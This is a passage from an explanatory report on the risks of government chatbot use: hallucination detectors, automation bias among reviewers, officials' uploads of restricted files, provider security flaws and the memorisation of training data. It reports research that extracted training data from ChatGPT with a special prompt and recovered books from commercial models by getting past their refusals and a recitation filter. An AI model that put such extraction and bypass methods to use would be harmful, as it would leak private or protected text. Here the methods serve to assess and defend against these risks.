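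The selector performed poorly on the other collection. At a threshold of 85 per cent, no more than about 15 per cent of the answers shown should be wrong. The actual share was 11.3 per cent on TriviaQA but 33.8 per cent on NQ-Open. Averaged over both thresholds, the selector scored slightly worse on NQ-Open than a system that declined every question. A filter tuned on public trivia could perform just as poorly on a department's own records, so a department that buys one would need several hundred of its own questions with known answers to adjust and test it.

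The error rates in the table are probably too high, because the automatic marking rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. An AI-assisted reviewer checked 62 answers that had been marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The 62 answers were not a random sample, so this result cannot be used to correct the whole table. The selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA after the corrections.

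Terven and colleagues also tried to train the model itself to abstain, in twelve runs with different reward schemes, and found no consistent improvement. One difficulty is that the training compares several answers to the same question. If the model answers every time, a penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally and has no effect on what the model learns.

### Detecting answers the model is unsure of

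Other detectors rely on the randomness in chatbots' output. A model's guesses tend to vary, so software can submit the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers differ. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known version of this method.

The software first collects several answers, perhaps ten. It then groups them by meaning, using a second model to judge whether each answer implies the other. "The treaty took effect in 1994" and "It has been in force since 1994" go into one group, so differences in wording do not count as disagreement. Finally it calculates the semantic entropy, which *HalluScan* (2026) gives as

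H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose five answers give 1994 as the date, three give 1996 and two give 1998. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and H is about 1.03 using natural logarithms. If all ten answers gave different dates, H would be 2.30. If all ten agreed, it would be zero. The department picks a cut-off, and the service withholds or flags answers that exceed it.

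This works without a list of correct answers or any retraining, which is useful to a department whose questions are secret. It takes roughly ten times as much computing per question, plus the comparisons. But it can only find errors that vary between answers. If the model gives 1996 all ten times and the right date is 1994, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten answers were correct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method targets arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, using the word more narrowly than US standards documents do.

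Models often repeat the same error across sampled answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinations in which all the sampled answers had the same meaning ranged from 39 per cent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 per cent on summaries of financial documents. The summaries are the closest to ordinary government work, and comparing the answers' meanings would have missed nearly all the hallucinations in them. This is probably because a model that misreads a document tends to misread it the same way each time.

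*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12 per cent of a small Llama model's hallucinations were identical across ten runs. The researchers then trained models to vary their answers more, so that uncertainty would show up as disagreement between runs. This might expose some guesses, but it should not help when a model has firmly learned something false.

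Token probabilities can catch some of the hallucinations that semantic entropy misses. *From Tokens to Semantics* found that, even when all the samples agreed, these probabilities usually showed more uncertainty for hallucinations than for correct answers. But depending on the dataset, 21 to 56 per cent of the unanimous hallucinations looked more certain than a typical correct answer.

Conflicting sources cause a related problem. Hintsanen built a detector that combined agreement between answers, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often picked one and kept to it, and the detector failed to flag 70 per cent of those cases because the answers were consistent and matched a source. The test included only ten such questions, but intelligence analysts routinely see contradictory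 reports.

### How well people catch the remaining errors

Whatever gets past the software reaches a person. The number of errors that also get past the person is

undetected errors = answers × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a chatbot gives 1.7 million answers a day, about one for everyone who has ever used GenAI.mil. If 1 per cent are wrong and staff catch 80 per cent of the errors, 3,400 wrong answers get through every day (1,700,000 × 0.01 × 0.2). If staff catch only 20 per cent, 13,600 get through. All of these numbers are invented, and the share that staff catch is the hardest to guess.

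Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, suggest some of what affects that share. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports one of the largest, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

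The participants were members of the public, not trained officers, and no lives depended on their answers. But the pattern is a concern for a department introducing a chatbot to its whole staff, because a short course might make cautious beginners overconfident.

A smaller trial with doctors suggests that even substantial training is not enough to prevent errors caused by bad AI advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with ChatGPT's advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group received sound advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second, even though the doctors could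 ignore the bad advice and some evidently did.

Reviewers may also become less careful as the model improves. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners look for weapons. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. It is uncertain whether this carries over to checking text, but if it did, a fiftyfold drop in the model's error rate would reduce undetected errors only about twelvefold.

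Human checking can work when people are shown which parts of an answer are likely to be unreliable. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people chose between cars using either ordinary search or a chatbot. The chatbot users were faster and about as accurate on routine questions, but did badly when the chatbot was wrong. They spotted far more of its errors when the parts of its answers likely to be unreliable were coloured. The colours depended on the model's own confidence, so they would not help with errors the model makes confidently.

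In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced overreliance by making people think before they accepted a suggestion, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so an office that adopted one would probably have to make it compulsory.

Opening the cited page is another effective check, at least for outdated facts. In tests by Walters and colleagues, when questions asked for a source, the outdated answers came with 33 relevant citations, and 27 of the cited pages contradicted the answer. Luna's claim about PayPal was harder to catch because the page it cited was also out of date.

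Even careful experts sometimes disagree. In the Stanford study, a fourth marker working from written instructions re-marked 48 of the legal answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85 per cent of them. A hurried official with no instructions would probably check answers less reliably.

### Why checking can cost as much as the work saved

In another example with invented figures, an officer takes two hours to write a briefing with 20 references by hand, and a chatbot drafts it in ten minutes. If each reference takes five minutes to look up and read, checking them all takes 100 minutes, so the officer saves only ten minutes. If two references are wrong and each takes 15 minutes to replace, the officer finishes 20 minutes later than without the chatbot. Magesh and colleagues describe the same choice for lawyers, who must either verify every statement and lose much of the benefit, or accept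 the risk of errors.

The officer could check only two of the references, chosen at random. That would take ten minutes and cut the total to 20 minutes, but it would miss 90 per cent of the false references on average, so most of the time saved would come from leaving errors in. Any estimate of time saved, including the one from the State Department's users, therefore has to count the time spent checking.

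Longer answers add to the work of checking. Westlaw's product averaged 350 words per answer, twice as many as Ask Practical Law AI, so its users had more statements to verify.

Whether checking is practical depends on how long an answer takes to check compared with how long it takes to produce. Software can establish in seconds whether a cited document exists and whether a quotation appears in it word for word, which would have flagged the missing articles in the health department's grant notices. A spreadsheet can recalculate a total. A summary is much harder to check because someone has to read the original, which takes a few minutes for a two-page cable but most of a day for a 300-page report. Checking a summary of the long report therefore uses up the time the chatbot was meant to save.

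## Secrets disclosed by users and by faults in the service

Checking a chatbot's answer does not protect the text an official supplied to get it. Some of the best-documented leaks of government information through chatbots began when someone pasted text into a public chatbot or uploaded a file to it. Faults in chatbot services have also exposed the chats of users who had made no mistake.

### What happens to a pasted document

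When an official pastes a confidential contract into the free version of ChatGPT and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the text before sending it to OpenAI, so someone listening on the network cannot read it. OpenAI's servers then decrypt it, because the model can only process readable text.

The service saves the contract in the account's chat history. Software scans chats for signs of abuse, and OpenAI's staff or outside contractors may read any it flags. They may also read chats to investigate a fault or answer a legal demand. Google warns users of its consumer chatbot, Gemini, not to enter anything confidential that they would not want a reviewer to see.

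The type of account mostly determines whether the provider may train later models on the contract. The table gives the main terms as of the end of 2025, except for ChatGPT Mil, which opened in August 2026.

| Service | Does the provider train on chats? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
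| Claude, personal account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to five years if training is on |
| Gemini, personal account | Yes, unless the user turns off activity storage | 18 months by default, but up to three years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Business versions of all three | Not by default | Largely up to the customer |
| ChatGPT Mil | No | Depends on the contract |

Consumer terms can change quickly. When DeLaCerda checked them in early 2025, Anthropic trained on users' chats only if they opted in. In August 2025 the company announced that it would train on chats from personal accounts unless users opted out. An official still relying on the earlier terms that winter would have been wrong. Providers cannot so easily change a negotiated government contract on their own.

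A court can require a provider to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI said it would still hold some data created between April and September. A contract that an official pasted into a personal account in July and deleted a minute later could therefore have stayed on OpenAI's servers for months.

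The court in that case also ordered OpenAI to give the other side a sample of 20 million older chats with identifying details removed. Removing names and addresses would not necessarily disguise a draft tender or a negotiating position. Criminal investigators can also demand chats. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data.

The provider's location affects who can make such demands. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek stores its data on servers in China, and DeLaCerda notes that US policymakers feared the Chinese government might have access to what Americans typed into it.

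### Whether other users can see it

When a user gives a commercial model a contract to summarise, the contract goes to the provider, and other users cannot open it or search for it. Summarising it does not change the model either, because the model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general and president of the company Forward Edge-AI, repeated a common but mistaken belief when he told ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, that information placed in a commercial model "becomes accessible to all".

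A stranger could get the contract from a model only if the provider included the chat in the training data for a later version, that version memorised the passage, and the stranger entered a prompt that made the model repeat it. DeLaCerda calls this theoretically possible but says developers often reduce the risk by doing much of the training before they open a model to users.

No government document appears to have resurfaced this way. The closest known case is from January 2023, when Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned staff about ChatGPT answers that closely resembled internal material. Nobody showed that the answers came from employees' chats. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, so OpenAI had probably not had time to train a new model on those chats.

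In May 2026, by contrast, journalists reported a leak that was open to anyone on the internet and did not involve a chatbot. A contractor's employee had reportedly stored passwords and cloud keys belonging to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site for sharing computer code. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, cited reports that the cloud keys still worked for 48 hours after the folder came down.

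A contract entered into ChatGPT could be seen by far fewer people, but the department can't control who they are. Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told ClearanceJobs that people should assume nothing they enter into public AI tools is private. That is a sensible rule for officials, even though Coffman's reason for it is mistaken.

Coffman also argued, more convincingly, that several sensitive but unclassified documents can together require protection as secret. An official might paste in a list of suppliers on Monday, a delivery schedule on Wednesday and a map of depots on Friday. None of these is secret, but the chat history would show how to disrupt a supply line. Someone who checked each document's marking separately would miss this risk.

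### The acting head of CISA

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), protects the networks of US civilian agencies. Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025. At the time, DHS blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, who could use DHSChat, an internal chatbot that keeps what they type on federal networks.

Politico, citing four DHS officials, reported on 27 January 2026 that Gottumukkala had uploaded contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. Three of the officials said Gottumukkala had personally asked for permission to use the tool soon after arriving, according to TechRepublic's summary of the report, *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", an older label for what is now CUI. Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar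 told ClearanceJobs that such documents can reveal an agency's suppliers, prices and internal processes.

DHS security software meant to prevent the loss of government data detected the uploads and issued several warnings in the first week of August alone, but the documents had apparently already reached OpenAI. Gottumukkala then reviewed the uploads with senior DHS officials. The department's acting general counsel and its chief information officer helped assess the harm, and CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel met Gottumukkala to discuss how to handle such material. DHS has not published any conclusion.

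CISA's spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, replied that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". McCarthy's published remarks do not address the documents, and permission to use a chatbot does not necessarily include permission to put restricted contracts into it. One of the anonymous officials told Politico that Gottumukkala had forced CISA to grant access "and then he abused it".

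The two sides also disagree about dates. McCarthy said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen, a reporter for the news site MeriTalk, noted that this does not fit Politico's account of warnings in August. Both could be true if the software flagged the uploads weeks late. Otherwise, either the officials or CISA had the dates wrong. The logs that would show which dates are right are not public.

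The number of documents is also uncertain. Pandagle (2026), in *CISA Acting Director's ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims*, reports at least four and attributes the figure to an internal audit. Freestone (2026), in *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, repeats the figure with a link to a letter from Grassley to Gottumukkala. But the letter gives no count, and in it Grassley asks for a list and a copy of every document.

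In that letter, dated 5 February, Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala eight questions and set a deadline of 19 February. He wanted to know whether the reporting was accurate, why Gottumukkala had needed the public version, and what guidance came with the permission. He also requested the unredacted findings of the internal review and asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents. If Gottumukkala had used an ordinary personal account, OpenAI probably could not have erased them that summer, because the court's preservation order was still in force.

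No reply appears to be public. In a June letter to CISA about the GitHub folder, Grassley still described the ChatGPT uploads as allegations that the agency's former acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information.

By then Gottumukkala had left. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) reported in February that he would become director of strategic implementation at DHS. The uploads were one of several controversies during his time at CISA, and no official has publicly linked the move to them. A senior DHS official praised his work in "a thankless task".

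There is no public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI saw the documents. The case is embarrassing mainly because the person who bypassed the usual block ran the agency responsible for other agencies' security. The software detected the uploads, so an official with less authority might well have received the same warnings. But DHS policy calls for a decision on discipline after such an exposure, and nobody outside the department knows whether it made one.

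### Flood victims' records in New South Wales

A contractor in Australia exposed far more personal information. The New South Wales government runs a programme that helps flood-affected homeowners in the state's Northern Rivers region to sell, strengthen or move their houses. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, the contractor uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows from the programme to ChatGPT. The file contained names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. The breach affected 2,031 people, according to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

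The health information came from case notes. People applying for government help with their homes could ask for special consideration because of their circumstances. Mumford (2025) reported in *Data breach analyses reveals no shared files* that the notes could include past illnesses and disabilities that applicants had described in support of these requests.

Monitoring software detected the file, as it had at DHS, but the authority took months to establish what was in it. One of its executive directors, Kristie Clarke, told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor had used a personal ChatGPT account and had at first handed over the wrong files. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the minister responsible, Janelle Saffin, was not formally told until 7 July. Residents learned of the breach in October, nearly seven months after the upload. Saffin called the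 delay unsatisfactory.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority has found no evidence that the data is publicly available or that any third party, presumably other than OpenAI, has had access to it. In an official register entry from March 2026, a year after the upload, the authority listed the length of time the information was available as "Ongoing", so it evidently could not say that the copy was gone.

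One of its remedies was to stop staff from downloading this kind of file from the programme's database. This protects against leaks through chatbots, and also against staff emailing the spreadsheet to the wrong person or losing a laptop that contains it.

### How many officials use unapproved tools

Surveys suggest that unapproved use is common, but they measure different things. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved, compared with 34 per cent of professionals overall (Butler, 2026, *Shadow AI in government*). In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that half of the public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools, while only 22 per cent of public-sector organisations had adopted AI.

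Some public tools are approved, so the Canadian figure may include people who were following the rules. But some people probably won't admit in a survey to breaking rules, which would make the 27 per cent too low. Both companies also sell services to organisations worried about this problem.

Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, reports from Gallup data that in late 2025, 43 per cent of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year. This figure includes the use of approved tools, so it cannot be used to estimate leaks.

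Network records do not rely on employees to report their ChatGPT use honestly. In the Australian state of Victoria, nearly 900 employees of the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, almost 13 per cent of its workforce, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, according to techpartner.news' *VIC case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*. That count may include people who only looked at the site, and a department's network records would usually miss employees who used ChatGPT on their own phones.

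The Victorian information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024) describes how a worker used ChatGPT to draft a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The commissioner concluded that OpenAI now held the information and could decide how to use or disclose it. The worker's report also got personal details of the case wrong, so the child may have been harmed by both the disclosure and the errors. When the department reviewed a year of cases handled by the worker's unit, it found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them.

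None of these figures measures how often officials enter protected information. Butler cites a survey in which 43 per cent of AI users said they had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, but the survey covered all industries. A department could get a better estimate from its own records by counting the files staff upload to AI sites and checking a random sample for protected material. The US tax service already has a reason to do this, because the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration told it to use traffic logs to identify the outside sites its staff visit, and to restrict access to them so that it does not inadvertently reveal sensitive information.

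### Faults on the provider's side

Even an official who follows every rule depends on the provider's software to hide their chats from other users. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI attributed this to a bug in open-source software it used for caching (keeping frequently needed data ready for quick access).

ChatGPT's servers sent many users' requests over shared connections and expected the replies in the same order. If the service cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next person to use it could receive someone else's data. OpenAI made a change that caused many more cancellations, and took ChatGPT offline the same day to repair the bug. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were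 active during a nine-hour period.

Even a chat title can reveal sensitive information. A stranger who saw "Draft statement on ambassador's recall" would learn most of what a foreign ministry wanted to hide. A separate government service would keep such a title from the public, but a similar bug there could still show it to officials with no need to know.

DeepSeek's leak in January 2025 had a simpler cause. One of its databases was on the open internet without a password, and researchers at the security company Wiz found it. The database exposed more than a million records, including text that users had typed, as DeLaCerda mentions. DeepSeek closed it less than an hour after Wiz warned the company. Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, told Reuters that the database was so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

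In July 2025, Fast Company reported that private-looking ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google searches. The software worked as OpenAI intended. Users who created a link to share a chat could tick a box that let search engines list it, and many apparently did not understand what that meant. OpenAI removed the option within about a day and worked with search engines to take down the results, but a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 chats. That August, Forbes found more than 370,000 conversations from xAI's Grok in search results. Grok's users had only pressed a share button, with no warning that the page would be public.

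More serious flaws have appeared since. Ofonagoro (2026) reported one on 9 September in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session*. Less than six weeks later, the security firm Parameter Labs told OpenAI about another. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the firm's findings, explains that an attacker could hide code in a shared chat. If someone logged in to ChatGPT's website opened the link to that chat, the code could copy their private chats and act through their account.

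OpenAI rated the flaw critical on 21 October and finished fixing it on 26 October, eight days after the firm reported it. The researchers tested it only on their own accounts, so their tests harmed nobody, but someone else could have found the flaw earlier. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT Mil ever had the same flaw.

| Incident | Known extent | Time to repair | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
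| ChatGPT caching bug, March 2023 | 1.2% of active paying subscribers for payment details; unknown for chat titles | Offline the same day | None known |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Over a million records; number of people unknown | Under an hour after the warning | None known |
| ChatGPT shared chats, July 2025 | Nearly 100,000 chats collected | About a day after press coverage | Outsiders read and copied chats |
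| Grok shared chats, August 2025 | Over 370,000 chats | Unclear | Outsiders read chats |
| ChatGPT shared-link flaw, October 2026 | Anyone logged in on the web who opened a malicious link; no count | Eight days after the report | None known |

Most of the repair times are measured from when somebody told the provider or the press, so they understate how long the data was exposed. OpenAI paid the researchers $5,000 for the October flaw. A foreign intelligence service would probably value access to officials' chats at much more than that, and would have no reason to report such a flaw.

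An attacker could use a flaw like this to take whatever is still in the account. If an official has used the same account for two years, that could include every document pasted into it. Deleting old chats reduces what can be taken, but only if the provider actually erases them.

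## Training data that a model can repeat

Deleting a chat does not undo any training the provider has already done on it. A model can memorise passages of its training text, meaning it stores them in its parameters and can reproduce them later. Getting a model to output such a passage is called extraction.

Models memorise only part of their training data. They store memorised passages by giving certain continuations a very high probability, not by keeping a list of them in a file. Pretraining encourages memorisation to some extent, because a model that has stored a passage can predict it almost perfectly.

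### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) found in *The Secret Sharer* that even a tiny model can memorise a sentence irrelevant to its task. They inserted one sentence containing a US social security number into five megabytes of financial news, then trained a model with about 600,000 parameters on the text. The model was too small to store the whole collection, but it supplied the rest of the number when the researchers gave it the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits.

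To measure this, the researchers used canaries, which are random secrets that a tester plants in the training data. After training, the tester ranks the canary against every other value it could have had, from the most to the least probable according to the model. The score is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the secret)

One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. The canary ranked first, and log₂ of 1 is zero, so its exposure was about 30 bits, the highest possible score. An attacker guessing in the model's order would find the number on the first attempt, compared with an average of 500 million attempts when guessing at random. If the canary had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 20 bits, and the attacker would have needed only 1,000 guesses. A canary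 that the model has not memorised typically ranks near the middle of the list and scores about 1.

An ordinary user might never come across a secret that has full exposure. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. An attacker would have to search more cleverly or already know the first few digits. Scores are hard to compare between tests because the maximum depends on the number of candidates. A four-digit code that ranks first scores only about 13 bits, even though the model has memorised it as completely as a longer code with a higher score.

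Researchers still use the measure. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Comparing probabilities can reveal slight memorisation even when the model never outputs the secret.

### Discoverable extraction and membership inference

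Exposure can be measured only for a planted secret, so to find out how much ordinary training text a model can repeat, developers usually test for discoverable extraction, which is whether someone who has the beginning of a passage can get the rest from the model. They take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. The test works poorly on chatbots because they tend to reply to a text instead of continuing it, so a chatbot can fail to produce a passage that is still stored in its parameters.

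Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data. The tester already has the text and checks whether the model gives it a higher probability than similar text that was not in the training data. The comparison text must be similar because any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a higher probability than a string of unrelated words, regardless of which it was trained on.

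A membership test checks whether a particular document was in a model's training data. It recovers no text, but the result can be sensitive. If a police force trained a model only on files about suspected informants, evidence that a certain person's file was among them would reveal that the police suspected that person. Extracting a long, distinctive passage also shows that it was in the training data, but a membership test can find evidence of a document that nobody can get the model to reproduce.

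### Experiments up to 2023

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, picked out samples that looked memorised, and checked them against the training data. They recovered about 600 memorised examples without having planted any text in the training data.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorisation rose with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the length of the prompt. All three relationships were roughly log-linear. Each tenfold increase in model size, for instance, added about the same number of percentage points to the memorisation rate, a figure that the survey *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) gives as 19.

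The survey also reports that GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, completed 40 per cent of the test passages, while a GPT-2 model of about the same size, trained on a different collection, completed 6 per cent. The 6 per cent presumably includes text that is easy to guess, such as standard licences and lists of numbers. The researchers deliberately tested many repeated passages, some with up to 900 copies, so the 40 per cent figure does not apply to training data in general.

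Later studies mostly support these findings. *Shared Path* (2025) found that longer prompts drew out more memorised text from multilingual models, with a few exceptions. Larger models did not always memorise more. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that, in small test models, more layers increased memorisation and more training data reduced it.

These experiments used models that only continue text, and it was unclear whether post-training a chatbot would prevent extraction. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed that it did not. They found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output training data at 150 times its normal rate. The longest passage it reproduced word for word was just over 4,000 characters. They also extracted gigabytes of text from open models,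 including Pythia and GPT-Neo. They assumed an attacker who had never seen the training data, which is more realistic than a test that supplies half of each passage.

### Books recovered from newer models

In 2025 a group including A. Feder Cooper recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers could control exactly how the model chose its tokens. Most commercial services do not allow this, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried a similar method on four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026).

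The researchers gave each model a short opening from a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book. Two models refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. To rule out coincidence, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

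| Model | Safeguards bypassed at the start? | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank them. It also shows one of the books they extracted most successfully. They tried 13 books that they expected models might have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. As a control, they included a novel published after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

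All four models are now old, but the results still matter because long passages remained in the parameters even though companies had trained these models to refuse such requests and had added filters. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems three months later.

### How likely a government secret is to come out

The first Harry Potter book is among the most copied texts on the internet, but a contract that one official pasted into a chatbot may appear in the training data only once, if the provider's terms allow training on it at all. The closest test of this case is an experiment on Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails. Carlini and colleagues inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. Even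 the one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which ranked it in the top thousandth of candidates but far from first.

Smart Compose was much smaller than a current chatbot, and larger models memorise more, so the result does not rule out that an attacker could extract a passage that appears only once in a chatbot's training data. No equivalent test of a leading 2026 model appears to be public. But a model is unlikely to memorise a secret that appears once among trillions of words, and an attacker would also have to know roughly what to ask for.

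Fine-tuning on a small collection of documents can make a model more likely to repeat a passage from it. Google trained its Gemma 2 27B model on 13 trillion tokens, so a 50-token passage is one part in 260 billion of the training data. In a department's own collection of five million tokens, the same passage is one part in 100,000, and developers often train on a small collection several times. When Carlini and colleagues added a canary (a made-up test phrase) to 100,000 pairs of sentences for training a translation model, one copy made the phrase about 1,000 times more likely than chance. With four copies, the model memorised it completely.

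Government files also repeat information. Briefings quote cables, and email replies often include the original message, so a source's name could appear dozens of times in an internal collection even if the public has never seen it. Many official documents open with standard headings, which would make it easier for an insider to prompt the model with the beginning of a passage. The order of training probably matters too. In *The Secret Sharer*, exposure jumped just after the model trained on the canary, then declined as training continued on other text. Fine-tuning usually comes last, so there is less training afterwards to weaken the memory.

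A department can test for this before the real training run. It can add canaries to the collection, some once and others many times, then fine-tune a trial copy of the model and measure each canary's exposure. The trial has to use the same settings as the real run. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy and found that one had memorised a canary far more strongly than the other.

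### Plans to train on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already in use on classified networks could read secret files given to them as input but did not learn from them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Training would build material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' parameters.

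A US defence official told the magazine that the work would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of each model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department intended to try the method first on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images.

Seven companies signed the May agreements to run commercial models on classified networks, Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The plans to train models on classified data go further than those agreements. By September, commercial models from several suppliers were in use on classified systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. No official appears to have publicly confirmed that training on classified data has begun.

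If the whole Defense Department shares one model trained on classified data, staff could receive information they are not cleared to see. In Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, considers this the main risk and is less worried about secrets reaching the public.

A shared file system can keep users from seeing documents above their clearance by checking it before opening a file, but a model's parameters have no classification labels to check. Training on a top-secret report makes small changes to billions of numbers, which also change with every other document, so nobody can restrict access to only the part that came from the report. Any answer might draw on any document in the training data. The department would therefore have to treat the model and everything it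 produces as having the highest classification of any document used in training, unless a reviewer decided otherwise.

The need-to-know principle restricts use of the model further. If the training data includes files from five special access programmes, a user should have access to all five, and there may be very few such people. Broadening the training data to make it more widely useful therefore reduces the number of people who can use the model.

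The department could avoid the problem by training a separate copy for each grade. Each copy could safely learn from material at or below its own grade, but never above it. Separate copies would fit the Pentagon's aim of deploying advanced AI "across all classification levels", in the words of an official quoted in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*. But the department would have to retrain and retest each one whenever the developer released a better model.

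Tests for memorisation would not justify moving the top-secret copy to a lower network. A failed extraction attempt may mean only that the testers did not find the right prompt. When GPT-4.1 refused to continue a book, Ahmed and colleagues sometimes got it to comply by sending the same request later.

### Deduplication and output filters

Since repeated passages are the easiest to extract, developers search the training data for copies and delete them. This deduplication reduces memorisation but does not eliminate it, because models can memorise passages that appear only a few times. It can also miss secrets, which are often facts that can be stated in many ways. Forty cables could mention the same source in 40 different sentences, and software that looks for matching passages would keep them all.

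Output filters work after training, by comparing the model's answers with protected text and blocking any that match. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a filter against reciting copyrighted material, which stopped some of Ahmed and colleagues' early attempts to extract it, but they got past the filter by adjusting their settings and requests. A filter that looks for exact wording would also miss a paraphrase or a translation. To recognise a secret, a filter usually needs a copy of it or something derived from it, so the department has to protect the filter as well as the model.

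### Differential privacy

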